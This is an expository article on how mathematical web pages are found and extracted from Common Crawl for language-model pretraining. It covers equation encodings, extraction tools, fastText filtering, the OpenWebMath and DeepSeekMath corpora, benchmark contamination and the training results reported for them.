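# Mathematical web data mined from Common Crawl: OpenWebMath, DeepSeekMath and MegaMath

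## How mathematics is stored on web pages and in Common Crawl

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, called the corpus, split into tokens that are each a word or a piece of a word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make the correct token more probable. The model therefore learns to continue the kinds of text in the corpus, whether worked solutions to quadratic equations or garbled equations.

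Much of this text comes from the web, and the largest public archive of web pages is Common Crawl. Three projects have mined it for mathematics: OpenWebMath (2023), the DeepSeekMath Corpus (2024) and MegaMath (2025). Each had to find the mathematical pages among billions of others. Each also had to do text extraction, which turns a page's HTML (the tagged source code that a browser displays) into clean text, without losing the equations. Both steps are difficult because of how people write formulas on the web and how Common Crawl saves them.

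### What the archive holds

Common Crawl is a non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. According to its *About* page, its archive goes back to 2008 and exceeds 10 petabytes, with a new snapshot about once a month. The October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages, according to its *Blog*. Developers of language models rely on Common Crawl heavily. For example, OpenAI took more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from filtered Common Crawl text.

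Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample of the web that does not generally include any whole website. Its snapshots also overlap. In the snapshot described in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages have addresses that the crawler had never visited, so about two thirds came from return visits. Merging snapshots therefore requires deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies.

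Two of Common Crawl's file formats matter here. A WARC file holds the web server's raw response, including the page's complete HTML, while a WET file holds only the plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from that HTML. The WET files are far smaller, at 5.84 tebibytes compressed against 84.78 for the WARC files in August 2026, and they spare users the work of extraction. Several well-known general corpora, including C4 and Dolma, started from WET files, according to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). However, WET text can include boilerplate, which is the menus, adverts and footers around the main content. The sample WET record in Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide, from the Wikipedia article on Saturn, opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu", "Donate" and other navigation labels. The loss of the HTML tags is a bigger problem for mathematics, because the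 tags often carry the equation.

### How authors write equations in HTML

HTML pages store formulas in several ways. Most authors who need formulas type them in LaTeX, the standard notation in which `\frac{1}{2}` stands for one half. They put the LaTeX between dollar signs in the page's text and load a script called MathJax. When a browser opens the page, the script finds the dollar signs and replaces the text between them with a typeset formula. Other pages use MathML, a family of tags that mark up a formula's structure. For example, one tag marks a fraction, and the next two hold its numerator and denominator. Some blogs show each formula as an image and keep the LaTeX in the image's URL. Authors who need only simple formulas use HTML's superscript and subscript tags.

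The crudest form of text extraction deletes every tag and keeps what is left. Its effect depends on the encoding:

| Encoding | HTML source | Text after deleting the tags |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX for MathJax | `$\frac{1}{2}$` | `$\frac{1}{2}$` |
| MathML | `<math><mfrac><mn>1</mn><mn>2</mn></mfrac></math>` | `12` |
| Image | `<img src="latex.php?latex=\frac{1}{2}">` | (nothing) |
| Superscript | `x<sup>2</sup>` | `x2` |
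| Subscript | `x<sub>2</sub>` | `x2` |

Stripping the tags from MathML turns the equation "one half squared is one quarter" into `(12)2=14`. A later program cannot reliably repair the text, because `x2` may have been x squared or the second of several variables called x. Some MathML formulas also carry a LaTeX copy in an annotation tag, and stripping the tags from these gives the formula twice, first garbled and then intact: `12\frac{1}{2}`.

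*OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of documents in its finished corpus that contain each encoding. MathJax formulas appeared within a line of text in 50.27% of documents and on a line of their own in 23.37%. Formulas in images appeared in 6.96%, plain MathML in 3.28%, and MathML with a LaTeX annotation in 2.35%. A document can be counted under more than one encoding. The count covers only pages that the project's software recognised and kept, so it probably understates encodings that the software handled badly. It also excludes superscript and subscript tags.

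By these numbers, the most common encoding also survives tag-stripping, but it is hard to recognise in the archived pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sent it, before any script has run. In a mailing-list reply to Shawn (2019), *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc*, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that the archive serves people who process web data, so it keeps only the HTML, without the JavaScript, stylesheets and images that determine how a page looks. In a live browser, MathJax would have turned each formula into distinctive tags. The archive has only text with dollar signs in it, and most dollar signs on the web are not around formulas. For example, if a shop's page contains the line `a pen for $3 and a book for $20`, software that treats dollar signs as equation marks will identify `3 and a book for` as a formula.

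A MathJax script is one sign that a page contains formulas, but a site may load the script under another name or from inside a second script. Page authors can also choose delimiters other than the dollar sign. WET files usually lack the script tags that would show whether a page loads MathJax. Paster and colleagues therefore worked from the WARC files and wrote their own rules for detecting formulas.

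General-purpose extraction tools do not solve the problem, because they rely on rules of thumb for separating articles from boilerplate. The tool jusText, for instance, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its density of links and its share of very common words such as "the" and "of". A displayed equation is short and contains no common words, so it looks much like a menu item. Paster and colleagues found that jusText discarded sections containing mathematics. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, which describes a later corpus from NVIDIA, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) found that jusText and its two main rivals, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, often corrupt or delete equations.

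The choice of extractor apparently matters little to a model trained on ordinary prose, but it can matter a lot when a page's layout carries meaning. Li and colleagues trained models on text from Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText and found no consistent winner on standard language tests. They also used each tool to extract web pages with data tables, and trained models of 7 billion parameters on a mixture that was one-fifth table pages. On a test of questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText, which generally drops tables. Equations differ from tables, but extraction affects them through the same mechanism.

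### Cheap tests for rare pages

Extraction is only worth doing on pages that contain mathematics. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues estimate that mathematical content makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, which by their count holds more than 300 billion documents across all its snapshots. Any test for mathematics has to run on every one of them, so asking a large language model to read each page is not feasible. The test that takes the least computation is a search for strings such as `<math` or `mathjax` in the HTML, but it misses pages with unusual markup and pages that discuss mathematics mostly in words.

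The usual next step is a fastText classifier. FastText, a program from Facebook's AI researchers, scores a text by its words and short word sequences. Each of these has a vector, a list of numbers that the program learns. To score a page, fastText averages the vectors and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n}{n}$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_n$ are the vectors of the words and word sequences on the page, $w$ is another learned vector, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the page is mathematical. Training requires a positive set of pages and a negative set. The positive set is the seed corpus, which contains known examples of what the user wants. The negative set can be random web pages, as it was when OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-3. A few of these will happen to be good pages, but they do little harm because they make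 up less than 1% of the set. The program adjusts all the vectors until $p$ is near 1 for the positive set and near 0 for the negative set.

After training, each word raises or lowers the score by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the page, apart from the page's length. "Theorem" and "suppose that" will raise it, and "add to basket" will lower it. Scoring a page takes only some look-ups and additions, so fastText runs quickly on an ordinary processor. But because each word counts separately, the score does not capture a page's reasoning, and a shop that sells algebra textbooks may well outscore a good explanation in plain language. Results depend heavily on the seed corpus, and the DeepSeekMath team later enlarged theirs in rounds, adding pages found in earlier rounds.

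The user still has to choose a threshold, the score above which a page is kept. Lowering it raises recall, the share of wanted pages that the classifier finds, but usually reduces precision, the share of found pages that are wanted. Precision can fall sharply when wanted pages are rare. Suppose that 10,000 pages in a million are mathematical. A strict threshold might catch 6,000 of them and admit 0.1% of the other 990,000 pages, which is 990. Recall is then 60% and precision 86%. A looser threshold might catch 9,000 and admit 2% of the others, or 19,800 pages. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 31%.

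These figures are invented, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to train a better classifier of this kind. Every gain in recall brought a drastic loss of precision, so they instead collected the addresses of pages that earlier projects had found. Li and colleagues give measured figures for general web text, where a fastText classifier scores pages for quality. When they kept the top 18% of pages instead of the top 11%, the corpus grew from 386 to 650 billion tokens. The average on one set of language tests barely changed (47.4 to 47.1), but the score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, fell from 52.9% to 47.4%.

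### Two tests and a private precedent

Researchers evaluate a mathematical corpus by training a model on it and testing the model on math problems. Work on web mathematics consistently uses two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether (48 + 24 = 72). MATH contains 12,500 competition problems with LaTeX in their statements. One of medium difficulty is to find where the line through (5, 10) parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis. The slope is 4, so 10 = 4 · 5 + b, and b = −10.

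Current models have largely solved both collections, so a score from 2022 or 2024 doesn't reflect what AI can do now. The scores are now useful only for comparing training corpora. If the same model does better after training on one corpus than on another, the first corpus was probably the better training material. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues still used both tests this way in 2025.

The case for taking trouble over web mathematics goes back to Minerva, a model from Google. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, Google's general language model, and put it through continual pretraining, that is, further training of a finished base model on a chosen corpus. The new material was 17.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and 21 billion tokens of scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv, in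 equal shares, with 5% general text mixed in. Scores with one attempt per problem were as follows:

| Parameters | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

Models of every size made large gains on MATH. The largest model barely improved on GSM8K, perhaps because it trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new material, compared with 164 billion for the smallest. At the stated proportions, the smallest model made more than four passes through the web pages, while the largest made less than one.

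To test whether the models had already seen the answers, Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved most confidently, searched the web pages for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. They also reworded twenty problems or changed the numbers, and found no clear drop in accuracy. Practice on similar problems doesn't explain the result either, since PaLM's smallest version reached only 5.6% after fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems. A smaller concern is that the grading checks only final answers. From a hand check of 100 questions, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that 8% of the 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level.

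The table compares PaLM with PaLM plus all the additions, so it cannot separate the effect of the web pages from the effects of the papers and the extra training itself.

To collect web pages for Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues kept those whose HTML contained `<math` or `MathJax-Element-`, extracted the formulas from a few known tags, and discarded the roughly 20% of documents that had only MathML. When Paster and colleagues tried the same extraction rules on Common Crawl, they found hardly any of those tags. They suspected that Google had stored its pages after the scripts had run. The string `MathJax-Element-` supports this explanation, since MathJax writes it into a page as it runs. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the method with Common Crawl's files, and Google released neither Minerva nor its data.

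## OpenWebMath: extracting equations from Common Crawl

Keiran Paster, Marco Dos Santos, Zhangir Azerbayev and Jimmy Ba, of the universities of Toronto, Cambridge and Princeton, built OpenWebMath as a public replacement for the private collection of web pages used to train Minerva. They released the corpus and its code in 2023. They started from every Common Crawl snapshot available before May 2023, going back to 2013, a total of more than 200 billion HTML documents.

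### From archived page to readable text

The pipeline starts with tests that take little compute. It searches each page's HTML for strings such as `mathjax`, `<math` and `latex.php`. If it finds none, it searches the page's text for any of the 100 most common LaTeX symbols. If it finds none of those either, a fastText classifier called MathScore scores the text, and the pipeline keeps the page only if the estimated probability that it is mathematical is above 0.8. Under 1% of pages pass this stage, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be too strict.

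The software then looks for equations, before any general-purpose tool can damage them. It treats a page as using MathJax if the HTML contains the word "MathJax" or the page contains common LaTeX symbols. Next it searches for the MathJax configuration code, which specifies the delimiters chosen for that page. It adds these to a long list of default delimiters and treats everything between a matching pair as LaTeX. Other rules recover LaTeX from image addresses and annotation tags, and a style sheet converts plain MathML into LaTeX. To find encodings they had missed, Paster and colleagues repeatedly collected pages containing `\frac`, picked out those where their code found no equation, and extended the code.

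After removing invisible elements, buttons and clusters of links, the pipeline uses Resiliparse to separate the main text from the boilerplate. Paster and colleagues chose this tool partly because it was fast, processing 1,000 pages in 4 seconds, against 31 for jusText and 64 for Trafilatura. It tended to cut too much, so they altered the HTML beforehand. Finally, the pipeline deletes lines that contain stock boilerplate phrases and puts a backslash before every dollar sign that does not belong to an equation, so that models trained on the text can distinguish a price such as `\$3` from a formula.

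### MathScore and the other filters

A fastText language detector discards non-English pages, and the MathScore classifier then scores the rest. To train MathScore, Paster and colleagues took several hundred thousand documents from an early version of the pipeline and labelled each by whether it contained any of the 100 most common LaTeX commands. They then deleted all the LaTeX and trained the classifier to predict the label from the remaining words.

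A page might read "Suppose that `$f$` is continuous. Then `$\int_0^1 f$` exists." The command `\int` makes it a positive example, but the classifier receives only "Suppose that is continuous. Then exists." It has to learn that "suppose that" and "continuous" tend to occur near formulas. If the LaTeX had stayed in, the classifier could have scored almost perfectly by detecting backslashes, but it would have been useless on mathematical pages without recoverable LaTeX.

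The MathScore threshold depends on whether the extraction step found equations. A page with equations only needs a score above 0.17, because the equations are already good evidence that it is mathematical. This low threshold is meant to remove false positives, such as a thread about prices on a forum that loads MathJax on every page. Paster and colleagues read examples and found that pages scoring below 0.2 very rarely contain useful mathematics. A page without equations needs a score above 0.8, because its words are the only evidence.

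The classifier's training labels mark whether a page contains LaTeX, not whether it contains mathematics. A page of school arithmetic in plain text counts as a negative example, so the classifier probably scores elementary material too low.

The next filter uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

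where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it. Perfect prediction gives 1, and garbled text gives very high values. The pipeline uses a small, fast model trained on ProofPile, an earlier collection of mathematical papers, reference works and forum posts, and drops pages with a perplexity above 15,000.

Paster and colleagues deduplicated the documents with SimHash, which gives similar documents similar short strings of bits. Finally, they checked the largest domains and the longest documents by hand and removed poor or non-mathematical sites, user profiles, search results and sites that host only abstracts.

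### What the corpus contains

OpenWebMath contains 6.3 million documents with 14.7 billion tokens, slightly fewer tokens than Minerva's web pages. The documents come from 131,206 domains, but the top 100 supply 46% of the characters. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, accounts for 18% of documents and just under 10% of characters. Physics Forums accounts for another 4.7% of documents. The pipeline found at least one formula in 91% of documents, so only a small share of the corpus entered under the stricter threshold.

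Paster and colleagues also warn that a finished corpus can look clean even when its extraction was bad. If a tool mangles a website's equations, the text gets a poor perplexity score and the filters remove it. The remaining documents read well, so nobody notices that a good site is missing. The researchers therefore advise tuning the extraction on varied pages before applying any filter.

Li and colleagues later measured a similar effect on general web text. They extracted the same pages with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied identical filters and deduplication to each version. Only 39% of the pages that remained were kept with more than one tool. Deduplication may explain some of the disagreement, because it picks arbitrarily among copies. But in 7.6% of the larger domains, at least four fifths of the remaining pages were kept with only one tool. Pooling the three versions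 yielded up to 71% more tokens. The average score on the main set of language tests stayed about the same, although the MMLU score fell from 52.9% to 50.8%. The study did not examine formulas, where the losses could be larger.

### Training experiments

To test the corpus, Paster and colleagues trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 14.7 billion tokens. One was trained on OpenWebMath, one on ProofPile, one on an equal mixture of the two, and one on The Pile, a general corpus. They also compared these models with Pythia, an existing model of the same design trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile. The table shows selected results; lower perplexity is better.

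| Training text | GSM8K perplexity | MATH intermediate algebra perplexity | MATH easiest algebra, correct | LILA multiarith, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.203 | 1.842 | 2.81% | 9.77% |
| ProofPile | 2.235 | 1.574 | 2.81% | 8.04% |
| OpenWebMath | 1.908 | 1.595 | 5.62% | 16.67% |
| Mixture | 1.897 | 1.530 | 5.06% | 13.22% |
| The Pile, 300 billion tokens (Pythia) | 1.943 | 1.636 | 3.93% | 21.80% |

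Paster and colleagues' main claim is that training on OpenWebMath works better than training on twenty times as much general text. This holds for perplexity, where the OpenWebMath model did better than Pythia on GSM8K and on all seven subjects in MATH. It doesn't hold for LILA multiarith, a set of arithmetic problems used to test coding ability, where Pythia scored 21.80% and the OpenWebMath model scored 16.67%. The model trained on only 14.7 billion tokens of The Pile scored 9.77%, so Pythia's lead is probably due to the amount of text it was trained on.

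ProofPile did slightly better than OpenWebMath on intermediate algebra but worse on the other six MATH subjects. Its sources include the MATH dataset, which may have helped. The algebra accuracies are weak evidence. They are all multiples of 1/178, which suggests that the test had 178 questions. If so, the OpenWebMath model answered ten correctly and Pythia answered seven.

Paster and colleagues had the resources to run the pipeline only once. They therefore have no ablations (experiments that change one design choice and hold the rest fixed) and cannot tell whether the equation rules, MathScore or the choice of sites produced their results. The corpus is also limited to English and omits the diagrams that some problems need.

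Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) continued training Code Llama, a programming model, on OpenWebMath, scientific papers and mathematical code. After 200 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model's score had risen from 10.5% to 36.4% on GSM8K and from 4.5% to 18.0% on MATH. Like Minerva's results, these don't show how much of the gain came from the web pages. In short trial runs, the mixture that best predicted MATH's training problems had twice as much web text as papers, but a mixture with the reverse ratio did almost as well (a perplexity of 1.487 against 1.478).

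Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), who present a rival corpus in *MathPile*, further trained Mistral-7B on a much smaller amount of data, 0.59 billion tokens from OpenWebMath alone. Its GSM8K score fell from 47.4% to 43.2% and its MATH score from 10.1% to 7.9%. They suggest that substantial gains from OpenWebMath require training on more tokens.

### Later measurements of extraction

Two years after OpenWebMath, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, scored how well extraction tools preserve formulas. Annotators prepared correct text for 545 web pages, of which 257 contain formulas. The score compares each extracted formula with the correct one:

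$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

The edit distance is the number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. If the correct formula is `\frac{1}{2}`, which has 11 characters, and the tool returns `12`, nine are missing and the similarity is 0.18.

Resiliparse averaged 0.68 and Trafilatura 0.61. The team's tool, MinerU-HTML, reached 0.94. It uses a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to label each block of a page as main content or boilerplate, then converts the formulas with dedicated rules.

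Ma and colleagues tested Resiliparse as general corpora use it, without the equation rules that Paster and colleagues added for OpenWebMath, so these figures do not measure OpenWebMath's extraction. The unmodified tool typically kept a formula's characters but lost the delimiters and structure around them, which is the kind of damage those rules should prevent. The score of 0.68 therefore supports the decision to modify the tool, but the modified version's score is unknown.

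Models trained on MinerU-HTML's text averaged 50.8% on 13 general tests, compared with 49.7% for models trained on Trafilatura's text. None of the tests was specifically about mathematics, so the study also doesn't show that intact formulas improve mathematical reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with Wikipedia's mathematical articles. Their first conversion tool had garbled the LaTeX, so they trained Mistral-7B separately on the faulty and the corrected text. The model trained on corrected text scored 50.0% on GSM8K, against 47.2% for the other, and 10.0% on MATH, against 8.6%. Its MATH score was still no higher than Mistral's before the extra training. The comparison covers one small source, but it suggests that broken formulas do some harm.

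### Test problems in the corpus

Much of OpenWebMath comes from forums where people discuss problems like those in the MATH benchmark, so training on it might expose a model to the test questions. According to Wang and colleagues, the pipeline did not include decontamination, the removal of documents that contain test questions or answers. They found at least 195 occurrences of MATH test questions in the corpus, many of them repeats.

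Azerbayev and colleagues searched more thoroughly, looking for any 30 consecutive words (a 30-gram) that appeared in both a test item and a document. OpenWebMath contained matches for 348 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, or 7%, and for 34 of the official solutions. For GSM8K they found only two problems and no solutions. They then read 100 matches between MATH problems and web documents. In 50 cases the document gave the correct answer, nearly always with a different solution from the official one. In 41 it gave no solution, and in 9 the answer was missing or wrong.

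The next question is whether these matches raised the scores. Azerbayev and colleagues compared the accuracy of Llemma's 34-billion-parameter version on problems with and without a match, separately for each of MATH's five difficulty levels:

| Level | Problems with a match | Accuracy with a match | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 11 | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 28 | 35.7% | 40.2% |
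| 3 | 56 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 94 | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 181 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

These percentages amount to 60 correct answers on the 370 matched problems, about as many as the model would have solved at its accuracy on unmatched problems of the same level. Even if it had memorised all 60 answers, they would account for only 1.2 points of its 25.0% on MATH. Code Llama scored 12.2% before the extra training, so exact copies of test problems cannot explain most of the gain.

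Reworded copies are harder to rule out, since a 30-gram search misses them. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI's researchers removed MATH problems from their own training data by matching strings, but could not guarantee that no rephrased versions remained. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tested standard decontamination methods on programming problems in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), and found that no single method removed more than 6.5% of the training items that were equivalent to a test problem but worded differently. In separate experiments, mostly on logic and programming tests, training on such items could also raise scores on other questions from the same test. It is not known whether reworded problems on the web have the same effect on MATH scores.

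A controlled experiment with exact copies is consistent with the Llemma analysis. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on general web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy stayed near that of the uncontaminated models up to about 10 copies, then jumped at around 100. The gains disappeared when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Llemma's mixing proportions imply that its larger version was trained on OpenWebMath a little under twice. Each matched problem appeared in about two documents, so a typical one occurred roughly four times in training, which is within the range that had little effect in the experiment. However, this version of Llemma is about 100 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and larger models benefited more from the same number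 of copies.

Contamination may be more serious in newer models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 26% to 71% for four recent small models, compared with 15% for Pythia, and concludes that the recent models' pretraining data included part of the test. It does not trace the test problems to particular documents, so they could have come from web pages, exercise collections or other sources.

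## DeepSeekMath: retrieving 120 billion tokens with a trained classifier

OpenWebMath's first filter was strict, so it probably missed many mathematical pages in Common Crawl. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, searched for these pages using OpenWebMath as a seed corpus. The resulting DeepSeekMath Corpus has 120.2 billion tokens by DeepSeek's tokenizer, about nine times OpenWebMath's 13.6 billion.

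### The retrieval loop

Shao and colleagues first removed repeated URLs and near-copies from Common Crawl, which left 40 billion HTML pages. They then ran a loop of five steps:

1. Train a fastText classifier on known mathematical pages and random web pages. In the first round these were 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath and 500,000 from Common Crawl.
2. Score all the pages with the classifier, rank them, and keep the highest-ranked.
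3. Sort Common Crawl by domain and work out what share of each domain's pages the classifier caught. If the share is above 10%, treat the domain as mathematical.
4. Go through the mathematical domains by hand and mark the URL paths that lead to mathematics.
5. Add the pages under those paths that the classifier missed to the seed corpus, and return to step 1.

DeepSeekMath gives the example of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. The first classifier caught more than 10% of the pages on mathoverflow.net, so the domain counted as mathematical. The researchers then marked the path mathoverflow.net/questions, which holds the discussions but not other pages such as user profiles. They added every page the classifier had missed under that path as a positive example. This works because a URL is evidence of a page's subject that does not depend on its text. The classifier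 missed these pages because they were too unlike its training examples, so adding them teaches it a wider range of mathematical writing.

To decide how much to keep, Shao and colleagues trained models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. They kept 40 billion in the first round and had 89 billion after the second. In the fourth round, they found that the third had already collected nearly 98% of the data, so they stopped. The final corpus has 35.5 million pages, fewer than one in a thousand of those they searched.

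The 98% figure shows that the loop had stopped finding new pages, but not that it had found nearly all the mathematics. People check a domain only if the classifier has already selected a tenth of its pages. A university website where lecture notes make up 5% of the pages would probably never qualify, however good the notes are.

Unlike OpenWebMath's developers, Shao and colleagues decontaminated their corpus. They removed any text segment that shared 10 consecutive words with GSM8K, MATH or the Chinese tests CMATH and AGIEval. For test items of three to nine words, they removed pages with an exact match. This filter is much stricter than the 30-word search that found MATH problems in OpenWebMath, so verbatim copies are unlikely to explain the results below, though reworded problems could remain in the corpus.

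DeepSeekMath does not describe how the text was extracted from the HTML, so it is unclear how many equations survived. Its experiments are therefore better evidence about the choice of pages than about extraction.

### Comparison with earlier corpora

Shao and colleagues compared corpora by continuing the training of a general language model with 1.3 billion parameters separately on each one for 150 billion tokens. The number of passes over a corpus is therefore 150 billion divided by its size in tokens. Besides OpenWebMath and their own corpus, they tested MathPile, which is mostly scientific papers, and Proof-Pile-2, the mixture of OpenWebMath, papers and mathematical code used to train Llemma. The CMATH benchmark consists of Chinese primary-school problems.

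| Training corpus | Tokens (billions) | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 2.9 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 | 1.25 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

The model trained on the new corpus scored highest on these three tests and on the five others that Shao and colleagues ran. Each model was trained on the same amount of text, but this meant repeating OpenWebMath 11 times and using most of the DeepSeekMath Corpus only once. The new corpus is also partly Chinese. Its lead could therefore come from its size, the lack of repetition, its languages or the quality of its pages, and the final scores are not enough to separate these effects.

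Shao and colleagues partly address this by also comparing the models after 50 billion tokens, about one pass through Proof-Pile-2. The DeepSeekMath model was already ahead, and they conclude that their corpus has higher average quality.

The result shows that heavy repetition is not the only reason for the lead, but not that the new web pages are better than OpenWebMath's. In the Proof-Pile-2 run, papers, web pages and code were in the ratio 2:4:1. After 50 billion tokens, that model had trained on about 29 billion tokens of web pages, equivalent to two passes through OpenWebMath, and 21 billion tokens of papers and code. It may have fallen behind because it had less web text. A fairer test would train one model on OpenWebMath and another on an equally large English sample of the new corpus, for a single pass each.

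Chinese text in the DeepSeekMath Corpus explains much of the gain on CMATH. English and Chinese are the corpus's two most common languages, whereas OpenWebMath is English only. On multiple-choice questions from Chinese university entrance exams, training on OpenWebMath lowered the score from 17.9% to 14.2%, while training on the DeepSeekMath Corpus raised it to 23.6%. Chinese text is a less likely explanation for the gains on GSM8K and MATH, which are in English.

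Another experiment by Shao and colleagues gives cleaner evidence about the loop, although they do not present it that way. Their later tests used the 89-billion-token version of the corpus from the second round. A model trained on it for 150 billion tokens, apparently with the same settings, scored 20.5% on GSM8K, 13.1% on MATH and 37.6% on CMATH. Training on the final corpus instead raised these scores by 3.3, 0.5 and 3.9 points. The two runs repeated their data to a similar degree (1.7 passes against 1.25), so the last two rounds probably helped, mostly with elementary problems. This fits the suspicion that OpenWebMath's filters scored school arithmetic too low. The gain on MATH is only 25 problems out of 5,000, which could be chance.

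A corpus may not need 120 billion tokens to produce results this good. In *InfiMM-WebMath-40B*, Han, Jian and colleagues (2024) copied the first step of the loop, with 500,000 pages of each kind. They then had a large language model grade about a million of the retrieved pages, instead of marking URLs by hand, and retrained the classifier on the pages with high grades. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 26.1% on GSM8K after one pass through their 40-billion-token corpus.

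They compare this with 23.8% for the DeepSeekMath Corpus, which they appear to have taken from Shao and colleagues. The comparison slightly favours their corpus because their model started as a code model and DeepSeek's did not. Still, their corpus gave about the same score with a third as much text. *MIND* (2024) reports similar mathematical accuracy from synthetic conversations that a language model wrote from a small seed corpus.

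### The 7-billion-parameter model

Shao and colleagues next trained a larger model, DeepSeekMath-Base, on 500 billion tokens. Their corpus supplied 56% of these, so the model went through it about 2.3 times. The rest was code from GitHub (20%), scientific papers (10%), general text (10%) and mathematical code (4%).

The model scored 36.2% on MATH, against 33.6% for the largest version of Minerva, which has 77 times as many parameters. It scored 64.2% on GSM8K, against Minerva's 58.8%. Minerva scored higher on university science problems (17.6% against 15.4%) and on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU (63.9% against 56.5%).

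This was a striking result in early 2024, and Shao and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters is not the only thing that matters. Minerva's largest version was trained on only 26 billion tokens of mathematical material, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeekMath-Base. Even so, DeepSeek's mathematical training used about a quarter as much compute as Minerva's, since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. This comparison leaves out the earlier training of both base models.

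DeepSeekMath-Base also had a head start because it began as a code model, DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5. The finished version of that model already scored 12.5% on MATH, compared with 8.8% for the largest PaLM. Llemma's 7-billion-parameter version also began as a code model, which scored 4.5%.

### Code, papers and general reasoning

To test whether learning to program helps with mathematics, Shao and colleagues returned to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 150 billion tokens of mathematics in every run and varied what it trained on beforehand. In one run, they mixed code and mathematics together instead. The last column gives scores when the model answers by writing a Python program.

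| Other training | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH | GSM8K with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 13.1% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| 400 billion general tokens first | 19.1% | 14.4% | 37.2% | 14.3% |
| 400 billion code tokens first | 21.9% | 15.3% | 39.7% | 17.4% |
| 400 billion code tokens mixed in | 17.6% | 12.1% | 36.3% | 19.7% |

Training on code before mathematics gave the best results on problems solved without Python. Shao and colleagues conclude that code training improves mathematical reasoning, but the effect is small. On MATH, training on code first beat training on general text first by 0.9 points, or 45 problems, and the table reports only one run of each. Training on general text first gave slightly lower GSM8K scores and slightly higher MATH scores than no earlier training, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little. Code training helped more when models wrote Python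 solutions, which is less surprising.

Training on mathematics after code also weakened the model's programming. It solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, after the code stage but only 12.2% after the mathematics stage. Mixing the two gave 29.3%, but the model scored lower on mathematics without Python than it did with separate stages. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model this small cannot absorb both at once.

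Training on scientific papers had no clear benefit. The researchers trained the small model separately on MathPile and on a larger collection of 28 billion tokens from arXiv. Its MATH score rose from 3.0% to 3.3% with MathPile and 3.4% with the arXiv collection. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter code model on each collection for 40 billion tokens. Its MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.5% with MathPile and 11.1% with the arXiv collection, and it became worse at writing formal proofs for a proof-checking program.

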